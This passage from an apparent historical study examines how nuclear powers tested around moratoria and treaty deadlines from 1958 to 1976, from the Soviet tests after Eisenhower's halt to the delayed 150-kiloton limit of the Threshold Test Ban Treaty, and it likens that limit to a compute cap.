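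### Two tests after the deadline

Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, and American testing stopped. That day Sobolev, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, asked the Secretary-General to circulate his government's statement on ending nuclear tests (*Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*, 1958). The Soviet Union tested again on 1 and 3 November. Sands and colleagues list both tests as relatively small explosions in Siberia.

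In his statement of 7 November, Eisenhower said that these tests released the United States from its offer. He noted that the United States had stopped its series before finishing it, that Britain had stopped too, and that the UN General Assembly had asked the negotiating countries not to test during the talks. But he said the United States would continue its halt "for the time being" and would reconsider if the Soviet Union did not shortly make a similar promise.

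The Soviet Union had agreed to talks beginning on 31 October but had not promised to stop testing that day. American crews in Nevada had to fire their last devices by then or give them up, as they gave up Adams. A Soviet crew that was running late could therefore still fire a few days afterward, and the main risk was that the Americans would resume testing.

Eisenhower's behaviour had made that risk look smaller. His August offer applied only if the Soviet Union did not resume testing. The Soviet Union resumed on 30 September, a month before the deadline, and he went through with the halt anyway. After the November tests he again chose to wait. Calling off the halt over two small explosions would have ended, or at least endangered, the Geneva talks he had asked for.

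His patience worked for almost three years, as the Soviet Union did not test again until September 1961. In August 1959, almost ten months after the American deadline, the Soviet government publicly promised not to resume unless the Western powers did, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests*. If the two November tests were an attempt to exploit a halt that only the other side had accepted, the attempt was very limited. They may simply have been the end of a programme that had run late.

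### Was it a response to Hardtack?

The Soviet Union explained its autumn tests as a response to American and British testing. Soviet radio said the country had been "forced to resume", Time reported. Soviet officials claimed a right to catch up, apparently with the tests the Western powers had held since 31 March. There had been at least 43 of these by 9 October, according to the Federation of American Scientists. On 13 October, Deputy Minister Zorin told the General Assembly that at least 100 more Soviet explosions would be necessary, which suggests he was counting from a much earlier date.

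The timing gives this explanation some support. Hardtack I began on 28 April, so a decision to answer it would have left five months for preparation, compared with 39 days for a decision to beat Eisenhower's deadline. Five months is a much more plausible time to prepare 19 devices, along with aircraft and instruments, for an Arctic site.

The test counts fit less well with the idea that the Soviet Union aimed to match the West test for test. After 31 March the United States held 75 tests and Britain five. The Soviet Union held at most 29 in the same period, because at least five of its 34 tests that year came earlier. It stopped far short of the Western total, just as the American halt began.

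American experts favoured a third explanation, that the autumn series would have happened anyway. They knew that the United States needed about 18 months to prepare a full-scale test, and *Time* reported that they were certain Soviet planning had begun before the spring series ended. The *Times of India* observed that Soviet series were usually six months apart, so, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, the suspension had covered a normal gap. The State Department also saw the new tests as proof that the March suspension had been propaganda.

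The history of the site supports this view. The Soviet Union had also tested at Novaya Zemlya in September and October 1957. That year its navy began holding annual autumn manoeuvres there, some of which included nuclear explosions. The yearly totals also support it. The Soviet Union held 6 tests in 1955, 9 in 1956 and 16 in 1957. If the total had grown by the same proportion in 1958 as in 1957, it would have reached about 28, only six fewer than the actual 34.

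None of this rules out an effect of the deadline. Soviet leaders already knew before Eisenhower's announcement that a halt was possible, since they had been calling for one themselves and their scientists had spent July and August in Geneva discussing how to monitor it. They could have planned the autumn series as a last chance to test. The biggest difference from the year before was the pace, with 19 air tests in less than four weeks instead of two tests. Weather did not force the crews to finish in October, since they had tested at the site in February and March, and in 1962 they continued until 25 December.

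Soviet planners most likely expanded or sped up a series they had already planned because they expected a halt to testing. Without Soviet planning papers like the American approvals, it is impossible to say how many of the 19 tests were added. Moscow's claim that Hardtack forced it to test is a weaker explanation, although Hardtack gave it a convenient justification.

An American intelligence assessment from 1959, the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate*, concluded that the 1958 Soviet tests were leading to significant improvements in stockpiled weapons. It judged that Soviet designers would still like to test light tactical weapons, devices that used less nuclear material and bombs above 8 megatons, but had no overriding need to. The working group had listed lighter warheads and very large bombs as Soviet gaps in March 1958, so the autumn tests had apparently not closed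 all of them.

### Britain's hydrogen bomb

Britain had more to lose from an early ban than either superpower, because it had only just learned to make a hydrogen bomb. Its first attempts, over the Pacific in May and June 1957, yielded less than a megaton. A new design yielded 1.8 megatons that November. Harold Macmillan's government wanted proven weapons before an international agreement could stop testing, so it continued the programme, called Grapple, into 1958.

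Grapple Y exploded off Christmas Island in the central Pacific on 28 April 1958, the same day that Hardtack I began. It yielded about 3 megatons and remains the largest British test. Grapple Z followed with four tests between 22 August and 23 September. Two devices hung from balloons and yielded about 24 and 25 kilotons. Aircraft dropped the other two, which yielded about 1 megaton and 800 kilotons.

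The first Grapple Z test took place on the day of Eisenhower's announcement, so Britain must have prepared the series before the deadline was public, although Macmillan's government, as a close ally, had some warning. Britain did not rush to test at the end, but the expectation of a ban had shaped its plans for years. It held five tests in 1958, down from seven in 1957, but the combined yield rose from about 3 megatons to almost 5.

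Britain's need for more tests then fell when it signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States on 3 July 1958. American law had largely prevented the US government from sharing weapon designs with Britain since 1946. The two countries did cooperate on detecting Soviet tests. According to the appendix to Lay's memorandum, British stations sent their measurements to the American network, and laboratories in both countries exchanged analyses of Soviet fallout. The agreement allowed them to exchange information on the weapons themselves. The State Department's list of papers from late that summer includes a letter to Eisenhower about the first of these exchanges.

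Britain's tests had helped win the agreement by showing that its scientists could build a hydrogen bomb without American help. Once the exchanges began, they could learn from American designs what they would otherwise have needed more tests to discover. Britain later produced its own version of an American hydrogen warhead, and it did not test again until 1962, when it used the American site in Nevada.

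## The end of the moratorium and the atmospheric tests of 1961–62

The testing halt that began in November 1958 lasted 34 months. The Soviet Union ended it on 1 September 1961 and carried out 59 tests that autumn, including the largest man-made explosion in history. In 1962 the Soviet Union and the United States together carried out more tests than in any other year. The Soviet tests of 1961 were mainly a breakout, which is a sudden return to testing after a halt, using preparations made during it. A breakout can look like a surge in the yearly totals, but in 1961 no new ban was close enough to rush to beat. The evidence for a rush before a deadline comes from the second half of 1962.

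### A halt without a treaty

The American pledge not to test was due to expire at the end of 1959. That November Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, argued on television that the United States should resume testing, perhaps underground, according to Time's *Nuclear Test Debate*. Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, wanted to avoid a commitment in either direction. *Memorandum of Meeting*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records him suggesting that officials privately treat the halt as continuing from week to week, while publicly saying they had no present intention of testing. Eisenhower's statement of 29 December was close to Herter's suggestion. He declared the United States free to test but promised to give notice, which left the American halt with no end date.

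The talks in Geneva stalled over how to detect secret underground tests. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history by the physicist who had led the Los Alamos test division, covers them through the spring of 1961. The West wanted up to 20 inspections a year on each country's territory and later lowered this to 12, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. Soviet negotiators also withdrew their agreement to a single head for the control organisation and proposed three instead, one each from the Soviet bloc, the West and the neutral countries, who would have to agree on major decisions. In Vienna that June, President Kennedy told the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, that the Senate would never accept a treaty with such a veto.

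France, which had made no pledge to stop testing, held its first test in the Sahara in February 1960 and its fourth on 25 April 1961. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, accused the United States and Britain of prolonging the talks so that France could test, and warned that more French tests might compel the Soviet Union to resume. But France held no more tests before the Soviet Union resumed, as an American negotiator pointed out in September.

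### What the laboratories did during the halt

At Los Alamos, the most urgent work grew out of the hurried safety tests of autumn 1958. In June 1959 two designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that a weapon's safety seemed to depend on where in the high explosive an accidental detonation began. A weapon that had passed a test with the explosive set off at one point might fail if a crash set it off at another. According to the Los Alamos report *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), this put in doubt the safety of four weapon systems that had become operational in 1958. The armed forces restricted how crews could handle the weapons, and production of some stopped.

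The designers could not reliably calculate how a weapon would behave in an accident, and the halt ruled out ordinary safety tests. In August 1959 Los Alamos proposed hydronuclear experiments instead. The team would first fire an assembly with the high explosive of a real weapon but too little uranium or plutonium for a chain reaction. It would then add slightly more nuclear material to each new assembly until its instruments detected the beginnings of a reaction. From these measurements it could estimate how a complete weapon would behave.

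Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, insisted that the President understand what he was approving. McCone, the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, told Eisenhower on 18 December that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. On 29 December Eisenhower said publicly that the United States would continue "laboratory-type experimentation", a phrase broad enough to cover the new experiments without revealing them. The approval reached Bradbury in a message dated 31 December, which stated that an experiment of this type was "not a nuclear weapon test".

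Los Alamos fired the first of these experiments on 12 January 1960 and had done nine by 11 February, all underground at a remote site near the laboratory. It eventually did 35, and Livermore did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest Los Alamos yield, in June 1961, equalled that of four-tenths of a pound of explosive. On 7 August 1961, according to the Office of the Historian's *August 1961*, Kennedy approved raising the limit for laboratory experiments to one ton. The Soviet Union resumed testing less than four weeks later, and Los Alamos ended its programme.

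The experiments showed which weapons were unsafe, but whether the laboratory could fix them depended on which designs it had tested before the halt. For one weapon, it happened to have tested a safer version at full power, so the armed forces could modify their stockpiled bombs. In 1966 an American bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain, and the high explosive in one of these modified bombs went off without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that without the modification, the accident would have been over a thousand times as likely to cause a sizeable nuclear blast. For another weapon, which was about to enter production, the designers could specify a safe version but did not know how powerful it would be, so the weapon had to wait until full testing resumed.

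The laboratories also kept some ability to test. By May 1961 Los Alamos had five devices ready to fire if it had suitable holes. Crews in Nevada had built eight to ten underground sites for full-scale explosions, partly by charging the work to Vela Uniform, a programme on detecting underground tests. But the need for secrecy limited preparations. Reporters toured the Nevada site on 8 July and wrote about two tunnel complexes for nuclear tests. When Livermore's director, John Foster, argued that there was now no reason to hold back, General Austin Betts, who ran the Commission's weapons division, replied that his guidance was to do nothing the press could pick up. At the end of August the Commission had still not authorised the drilling of vertical holes or bought the necessary cable.

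The Soviet government had no such problem with reporters. During the halt it built an extensive new test area at Novaya Zemlya for explosions of about 100 megatons, as Khalturin and colleagues describe. Miners also began five tunnels there in May 1960, so the Soviet Union was preparing to test both underground and in the air again. Its designers had also continued to work on weapons. Preparing for the end of a halt did not violate any promise, and the Americans were doing it too, but on a much smaller scale.

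### Khrushchev's decision

Khrushchev decided in July 1961 to end the testing moratorium and told officials and scientists at a special meeting in the Kremlin. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Andrei Sakharov, one of the leading designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was the only person to object openly. He argued that new tests would bring little technical benefit and would damage international security. Khrushchev told him not to instruct politicians in their work. He said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people, according to sakharov.space, a website about the physicist.

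Khrushchev described the situation differently to John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, at the end of the month. He said that his scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb and that the Berlin crisis had added to the pressure, but that he had resisted so far. He told McCloy he had cheered the scientists up by saying that the United States would resume testing first, which would free them to test their bomb. Khrushchev had probably already decided to resume, so he may have hoped that an American test would spare him the blame for ending the moratorium.

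In February 1961 the American Joint Chiefs urged Kennedy to resume testing if negotiators did not reach an agreement within 60 days, and in a July Gallup poll Americans supported resuming by more than two to one. A scientific panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky advised Kennedy in August that the Soviet Union could have been testing secretly, that there was no evidence it had, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to test. Kennedy asked the panel's members whether they would still favour American underground tests if the Soviet Union was not cheating and would respond with atmospheric tests. Panofsky and Bradbury said no, and Foster said yes. Kennedy chose to prepare for underground tests without yet deciding to hold them, but he wrote to Macmillan that he doubted he could wait much beyond the end of the year.

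The moratorium might therefore have ended within months even if the Soviet Union had not acted. Meanwhile the dispute over Berlin was worsening. East Germany closed most of the crossing points to West Berlin in mid-August, and Kennedy sent more troops to the city. On 28 August the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, presented two more versions of a treaty in Geneva. The same day, the Soviet Union warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia.

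The public announcement came at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August, already 31 August in Moscow, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. American intelligence had warned the government in time to start drafting a reply, which the White House released two hours after the announcement. The Soviet statement blamed the French tests and Western threats over Berlin, and claimed that the United States was on the verge of testing underground and was only waiting for a pretext. The first Soviet bomb exploded in Kazakhstan on 1 September.

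### The Soviet series of 1961

The Soviet Union tested almost daily until early November. The foreword to Ogle's history gives 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The official Russian list on Nuclear Weapon Archive gives 59 for the year, and some other counts give 57. The gap between 45 and 59 probably consists mostly of small explosions that the United States had missed or not announced, as in 1958.

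Twenty-four of the tests were explosions in the air at Novaya Zemlya, with a combined yield of 86.2 megatons, more than five times that of the site's 24 tests in 1958. The Soviet Navy also fired two nuclear torpedoes there in October. One exploded under water with a yield of 4.8 kilotons. The other travelled 11 kilometres under water, then rose and exploded just above its target with a yield of 16 kilotons. The Navy then took the new torpedo into service. The other 33 tests took place elsewhere, including the first Soviet underground test, on 11 October.

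On 30 October a bomber dropped a 26-ton bomb over the site. Wellerstein (2021), in *An unearthly spectacle*, compares it to a small school bus. It was too big to fit inside the aircraft and hung partly below the fuselage. It fell by parachute for 188 seconds and exploded about four kilometres above the ground. The explosion destroyed every building in a settlement 55 kilometres away and broke windows up to 900 kilometres away. The official yield is 50 megatons, but Khalturin and colleagues prefer the 58 megatons given in Russian scientific papers. Even 50 megatons is well above the total yield of Hardtack I.

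The full design would have yielded about 100 megatons. The designers halved this by replacing uranium in the bomb with lead, which also greatly reduced the fallout. According to *The possibility of bigger bangs* (2021), an article on a nuclear history blog, when the designers started in July they reused the casing from a different bomb, planned in 1956 for 20 to 30 megatons. That project was cancelled but the casing stayed in storage, and in 1961 designers fitted it with more efficient technology that they had developed in 1958.

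On 6 September 1961, Khrushchev told Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, that the test series would make a 100-megaton weapon possible, but that its largest test would be 20 megatons (*Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers*, 1961, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Eight weeks later the Soviet Union tested a bomb at least two and a half times that size. Either Khrushchev misled Nehru or the government enlarged its plans during the series.

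Khrushchev gave Nehru the same general justification as the public statement, that his country had to strengthen its defences because nobody knew how the arms race would turn out. He did not mention needing to finish before a ban, and his response to a Western offer that week suggests he felt no such need. On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an immediate end to atmospheric tests that produced fallout, with no inspections. The agreement would have stopped the Soviet series after one test while allowing the United States to test underground. The Soviet Union tested again on 4 and 5 September and formally rejected the offer on 9 September.

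The Soviet Union resumed testing about two months at most after Khrushchev decided to do so. That was far less than the 18 months the United States had needed for a full-scale test, and too short to prepare dozens of devices from scratch. Kennedy later said that the Soviet Union had prepared to test while its diplomats were still negotiating. This is true of the test site, but it does not prove that Soviet leaders had planned from the start to end the moratorium. After nearly three years, weapons designers would have had new devices waiting in any case, and the government could decide quite late to use them.

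### The American return to testing

Kennedy resumed testing because the Soviet Union had, rather than because he expected a limit. On 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion, he ordered underground tests to resume. Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, complained that the United States was giving up a propaganda advantage. "We couldn't possibly sit back and do nothing at all", Kennedy told him. Two days before the order, Kennedy had still been offering to ban the most harmful tests.

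The Commission's engineers found it hard to test both quickly and well. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, asked what they could fire within two, four and six weeks. Glenn Seaborg, the new chairman of the Commission, objected that rushing a few small shots would use up scarce cable and delay later tests. He also feared that testing almost immediately would support the Soviet claim that the Americans had been preparing all along. In mid-August Betts had estimated that the existing equipment would provide useful measurements from only a few of the first tests, perhaps four.

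The first American device exploded in a Nevada tunnel on 15 September, ten days after Kennedy's order. It yielded 2.6 kilotons, according to the Department of Energy's official list. The United States conducted nine more tests by the end of December, all underground. Most belonged to the Nougat series, which continued until June 1962 and included more than 40 tests. The ten American tests in 1961 were a small response to the Soviet Union's 59, and their total yield was less than a hundredth of the Soviet total.

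The United States took much longer to resume testing in the Pacific. It had dismantled most of its test site at Enewetak during the halt, and the military organisation that ran the Pacific tests had shut down on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet announcement. In early September, a Commission official estimated that larger tests overseas would need at least three months of preparation. In October, Seaborg wrote to Kennedy about the technical possibilities of testing in Nevada, at Enewetak and from the air, according to the Office of the Historian's *October 1961*. A new task force under Starbird took over the planning. It needed another base, and Britain agreed to let the Americans use Christmas Island, where the British had tested their own hydrogen bombs.

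Some of the delay was political. In November Kennedy ordered preparations for atmospheric tests without yet committing to hold them. Later that month, according to a document in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal to return to the Geneva talks. In March 1962 Kennedy announced that testing would begin in late April unless the Soviet Union first signed a treaty with effective inspections. The Pacific series, Dominic, began on 25 April, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

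### The record year

The United States conducted 96 tests in 1962, 36 of them in Dominic. Aircraft dropped 29 of the Dominic bombs. In another test, a submerged submarine launched a Polaris missile with a live W47 warhead, which exploded over the Pacific. Livermore had tried to finish the W47 in the last days of October 1958. Five devices exploded at high altitude above Johnston Island, continuing work that Teak and Orange had begun. The largest, Starfish Prime, yielded 1.4 megatons at a height of 400 kilometres and damaged several satellites. Most of the other American tests that year were underground in Nevada.

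Dominic was mainly retaliation, in the sense that Kennedy would probably not have approved it without the Soviet series. But its contents show a different motive, since the high-altitude tests, the missile test and many of the bombs addressed questions that designers had been unable to settle since 1958. Ogle writes that during the halt the Commission had convinced itself that it would never again be allowed to test in the atmosphere. The Soviet return to testing gave American designers an opportunity they no longer expected, and nobody could promise them another. They therefore had good reason to include as many experiments as possible, even without a known deadline.

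By the official count, the Soviet Union held 79 tests in 1962. It exploded 35 devices in the air at Novaya Zemlya, with a total yield of 132.7 megatons. That was half as much again as in 1961, even though no bomb was as large as the giant one tested in October 1961. The series began in August, more than three months after the start of the American Dominic series, so it could have been a reply to the American tests. But the Soviet Union would also have needed time to study its results from the previous autumn and build improved devices.

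The Soviet Union tested 138 times from 1959 to 1962, all in the last two years. Over the four years, that averages 34 to 35 tests a year, almost exactly its 1958 rate, which suggests that the extra tests in 1961 and 1962 roughly made up for the two years without any. Making up for lost tests does not explain the energy released, however. Air tests at Novaya Zemlya averaged about 55 megatons a year over the same four years, compared with 16.2 in 1958. Soviet designers had moved on to much larger bombs, including six above 10 megatons.

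### The last weeks of 1962

By late 1962 the testing powers again had a date to aim for. In August the United States and Britain had offered the Soviet Union a choice between a complete ban with inspections and a ban without inspections that covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. On 6 November the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1762, which condemned all nuclear weapons tests and asked for them to stop immediately, and no later than 1 January 1963. The resolution was not binding, but it gave the testing powers eight weeks' notice of the date by which much of the world expected them to stop.

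The Soviet Union ignored the request to stop testing immediately but met the deadline. On 24 December it exploded a 24.2-megaton bomb, its second largest ever, and on 25 December, a week before the deadline, it carried out its last atmospheric tests. It then held no tests of any kind until March 1964.

The United States had held its last Dominic test on 4 November, two days before the vote, but it continued testing underground in Nevada throughout 1963. The resolution did not exempt underground tests, so on a strict reading it was the United States that missed the deadline. Both governments had stopped testing in the atmosphere by 1 January.

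The weather at Novaya Zemlya makes the Soviet timing look deliberate. The sun does not rise there in late December, blizzards are common, and the temperature from December to March averages −15°C. The Soviet Union had ended its 1958 and 1961 series at the site by early November. In 1962 its crews worked seven weeks further into the winter and then stopped completely. A series that was running late might have ended the same way, so the dates alone do not prove that the resolution or the prospect of a treaty caused the hurry.

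Khalturin and colleagues report stronger evidence from the tunnels at Novaya Zemlya. Miners had begun five in 1960, and two were ready by May 1961. Work on the other three stopped because the test ban negotiations were under way, and the Soviet Union put almost all the site's resources into completing its atmospheric programme. Underground tests could wait because they were likely to remain legal. Digging resumed in August 1963, just before the signing of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The managers had moved people and equipment to work that they might soon have to give up, as one would expect if they were preparing for a ban.

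At least part of the 1962 Soviet series was therefore a surge. The surge's size is unknown because no published Soviet plan shows how many tests the government would have held without the expected ban. A cautious estimate would count only the tests of the last weeks. The evidence from the tunnels could support a higher estimate, but Khalturin and colleagues do not say exactly when the digging stopped. The breakout of 1961, the American response and the backlog from the moratorium more easily explain most of the year's tests on both sides.

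### Fallout

Atmospheric nuclear tests released about 440 megatons of energy in total, according to the UN's scientific committee on radiation. More than half of that came from the explosions of 1961 and 1962. The committee puts the average person's yearly radiation dose from test fallout at 0.11 millisieverts at its peak in 1963, less than 5 per cent of the roughly 2.4 millisieverts people receive from natural sources. By 2000 the yearly dose from fallout had dropped to about 0.005 millisieverts. A small extra dose can still cause many cancers when it reaches three billion people, although nobody can identify the individual cases.

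Some places received much more than the average. A network of more than 500 Soviet stations tracked two main paths of fallout from Novaya Zemlya, one south to the Caspian Sea and the other several thousand kilometres southeast towards the Sea of Okhotsk. The torpedo that exploded above the water in October 1961 contaminated land near the bay where the Navy tested it. That land and the site of a 1957 explosion made up about 100 square kilometres that people still could not enter more than 40 years later.

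A bomb's size is a poor guide to its fallout, because most of the lasting radioactivity comes from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium. The 50-megaton bomb got only about 3 per cent of its energy from fission. Smaller bombs that got a larger share of their energy from fission and exploded closer to the ground could contaminate the surrounding land far more heavily.

When the Soviet government resumed testing, it acknowledged that the tests were dangerous but argued that nuclear war was a greater danger. It said it was taking "every possible step" to reduce the harm, as quoted in Bowdoin College's online history of the Kazakhstan test site. Public anger about fallout kept growing, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the Soviet and American governments more eager for an agreement.

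### Testing moves underground

The treaty of August 1963 banned the tests that spread the most fallout and avoided the dispute over inspections that had blocked agreement since 1958. Each side could detect large atmospheric explosions from outside the other's territory, so a ban on them did not need inspectors. Because the treaty left underground tests legal, the negotiators no longer had to choose between three and 12 inspections a year.

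Neither superpower rushed to test in the 66 days between the treaty's signing and its entry into force. Both had stopped atmospheric tests about nine months earlier, so a search for a surge that starts at the signing would miss any last-chance tests. The Soviet Union did its final atmospheric testing when a ban seemed likely but before there was a text to sign.

The treaty changed where the superpowers tested more than how often. The Soviet Union conducted 221 tests up to the end of 1962, all but two of them above ground or under water. After the treaty it conducted 494, all underground, although about a quarter were for peaceful purposes such as digging and mining. The United States was better prepared to move underground because it had been improving its methods since Hardtack II and had tested underground throughout the negotiations.

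American officials also prepared for another breakout. One of the safeguards that accompanied the treaty required the United States to stay ready to test in the environments where the treaty banned testing. The Commission paid for Ogle's history as part of this readiness programme, to help whoever might have to restart such testing. After 1958 the United States had let its Pacific test organisation decay, then needed nearly eight months to replace it.

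Soviet crews found underground testing harder than they had expected. Their first underground test at Novaya Zemlya, in September 1964, copied the one-kiloton yield and 100-metre depth of the October 1961 test in Kazakhstan. Radioactive gas appeared within minutes, whereas instruments near the Kazakhstan tunnel had detected none for three to four hours, because the Arctic rock contained more water and released more gas when heated. In October 1969 gas burst from a fault an hour after a pair of explosions and exposed more than 80 people to about 40 roentgens, eight times the American limit for all of Hardtack I.

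The treaty also set no limit on the size of underground tests. Between 1966 and 1975 the Soviet Union conducted 11 such tests in the megaton range at Novaya Zemlya. In the largest, on 12 September 1973, it exploded four devices inside a mountain, with a combined yield of about 4.2 megatons. The explosion brought down 80 million cubic metres of rock, which blocked a valley and created a lake two kilometres long.

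## The 1974 yield limit and its 21-month delay

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the nuclear agreement most like a compute cap, because it limited the size of each test to 150 kilotons and left smaller tests legal. The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the treaty was signed, and until then the United States and the Soviet Union could still test weapons of any size underground. American officials had asked for a delay so that they could finish testing large warheads, and they won extra money to speed up the testing. The Soviet Union held more underground tests than usual at its Arctic site in 1975, but its most powerful underground tests took place in 1973, before the treaty.

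### Choosing the limit

By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads and had less need for very large tests, according to the Soviet negotiator Timerbaev's memoir, *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007). Both governments also wanted an agreement to help ease tension between them. Some large underground tests had released radioactive material that crossed borders, in violation of the 1963 treaty.

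The Soviet weapons and defence ministries still hoped to keep some large tests. Timerbaev recalls that they wanted a sliding quota of one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. The American delegation would not discuss figures, and such a quota would have required closer monitoring than the Soviet side would accept.

In June 1974 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission also proposed a quota, of five tests a year, along with a limit at magnitude 5.8 on the seismic scale, according to NonPro Archive's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (2023). Seismic instruments measure magnitude directly, so neither side would have had to estimate the yield. But a bomb of a given yield shook the ground less in Nevada than at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the rock was harder, so a magnitude limit would have let the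 United States test larger weapons than the Soviet Union.

The negotiators wrote the treaty in about three weeks but left the yield limit blank. William Hyland, an aide to Henry Kissinger, then both Secretary of State and President Nixon's national security adviser, told Timerbaev how the two governments chose the number. The American military wanted 600 kilotons, Hyland said, but Kissinger thought this too high. Kissinger agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then changed his mind and had Nixon propose 150 at the Moscow summit. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, accepted after talking to his colleagues in another room. When Gromyko kept insisting on 200, the premier, Alexei Kosygin, told him to sit down and listen.

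General Ernest Graves, who worked on the American side, remembered the limit moving in the opposite direction. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview *Ernest Graves*, he said that he and his colleagues had got it raised to three times the original proposal, which implies that the proposal was 50 kilotons. The two men may have been describing different stages of the argument in Washington. Graves also said the military cared because more tests might let designers get the same yield from a warhead of half the weight, which could go on a smaller and cheaper missile.

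### Negotiating the date

In early June, before the summit, Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* passed on Nixon's order for the Defense Department and the Commission to draw up a programme that would complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by 1 January 1976. They were to submit it by 19 June. The government was planning a rush of large tests before it had a treaty, a limit or a starting date.

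Later that month the National Security Council discussed the treaty. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said several weapons programmes needed time for testing. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, said three of the warheads could be completed by 1 July 1976, and that his department and the Commission therefore wanted the limit to start no earlier. But he called them "marginal items", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. The published minutes do not name the warheads, and some nearby lines are still classified.

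When Gromyko met Kissinger on 1 July, he argued that the limit should take effect on 1 January 1976. He said the matter was important on humanitarian grounds and that waiting until July 1976 would weaken the treaty's authority. Kissinger replied that January was too complicated for the Americans. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day also records Kissinger's explanation that there would be "no restrictions at all" until the limit took effect.

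The next day they settled the date in a few minutes of haggling, which another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records. Kissinger jokingly suggested 27 May, his birthday. Gromyko offered 1 March, Kissinger asked for 15 April, and Gromyko then proposed 31 March, which Kissinger accepted.

The 21-month delay was almost exactly halfway between the two years the Americans had asked for and the 18 months the Soviet Union had offered. It ended three months after Nixon's deadline for finishing the essential tests. Graves remembered insisting on 18 months, which matches Nixon's original order better than the date Schlesinger gave. Gromyko did not ask for time to test in either conversation, although the delay gave the Soviet Union the same freedom to test.

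### Large tests before and after the limit

A 1976 American government statement, in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, says that both countries had carried out many tests above 150 kilotons in the previous decade. Timerbaev lists seven such American tests from 1969 to 1973, based on a newspaper report, and 18 Soviet ones, based on official records. At those rates, the United States would have held two or three such tests in the 21 months after signature, and the Soviet Union about six.

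The American plans implied a faster rate. Three unfinished warheads would have needed at least three large tests if each required one above the limit, and more if any device failed the first time, as many new designs had in 1958. Graves said he and his colleagues won approval and extra money for the high-yield programme because they knew such tests would soon be illegal. This is strong evidence that the American government set out to produce a surge in large tests. But plans and budgets cannot show how many extra tests it carried out, or how many it would have held anyway.

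The Soviet record is clearer for Novaya Zemlya, the site of the country's largest underground tests. Khalturin and colleagues give numbers and dates from which yearly totals can be calculated.

| Period | Underground tests at Novaya Zemlya |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 2 |
| 1973 | 3 |
| 1974 | 2 |
| 1975 | 4 |
| 1976–1990 | 19 |

The site held four tests in 1975, up from one or two in most earlier years. On 23 August crews exploded eight devices together, more than in any previous test there. That October they set off two tests at the same moment in shafts 22 kilometres apart. Crews usually tested between August and November, before ice closed the shipping routes, so autumn 1975 was their last normal season before the limit. Moving the start of the limit from January to March 1976 helped them little, whereas the Americans could test in Nevada all winter.

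The yields do not show the same rise. The site's two largest underground explosions, of about 4.2 and 3.5 megatons, took place in September and October 1973. Together with a smaller test, they released 7.8 megatons, about a third of the energy of all 20 underground tests there before the limit. Negotiators began drafting the treaty in spring 1974, so it probably does not explain the 1973 peak. At most six tests at the site fell within the 21 months, no more than expected from the earlier Soviet rate of large tests. Any large tests in Kazakhstan would raise the Soviet total.

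The Soviet evidence therefore supports a small rise in the number of tests at one site just before the deadline, but not a surge in the largest tests. The American evidence supports a planned surge in large tests, though the size of that surge is unknown. Neither shows a surge in testing as a whole. Smaller tests would stay legal, so the treaty gave neither country a reason to hurry them, although Article I, in the text published by FAS, required each to keep its number of tests to a minimum.

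After March 1976, the average yield of a test at Novaya Zemlya fell from about 1,190 kilotons to about 100. The Soviet Union continued to test there within the new limit, slightly more than once a year.

### Estimating yields from a distance

Each side had to estimate the yield of the other's tests from the tremors they caused. Hard rock transmits a stronger signal than soft or porous rock, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained in 1976 that the signal's strength also depends on the rock's density and water content. An analyst who did not know the geology could easily mistake a legal test for an illegal one.

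Small errors in measured magnitude cause much larger errors in estimated yield. Khalturin and colleagues describe two tests in southern Novaya Zemlya in autumn 1973, one with a magnitude of 5.89 and an estimated yield of 120 kilotons, and the other with a magnitude of 6.98 and a yield of 3,500 kilotons. If magnitude rises in proportion to the logarithm of yield between those two points, a reading 0.1 too high makes a 150-kiloton explosion look like one of about 200 kilotons.

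The problem had already appeared during the negotiations. Kissinger wanted to keep the Soviet Union from disguising weapons tests as peaceful explosions. He told Gromyko that, by American estimates, four such explosions had exceeded 150 kilotons in the previous three years. But according to the figures Timerbaev gives, no Soviet peaceful explosion yielded more than about 140 kilotons. If these figures are right, the Americans had overestimated all four. Kissinger himself warned that estimates for explosions away from the known test sites could vary by a factor of two or three.

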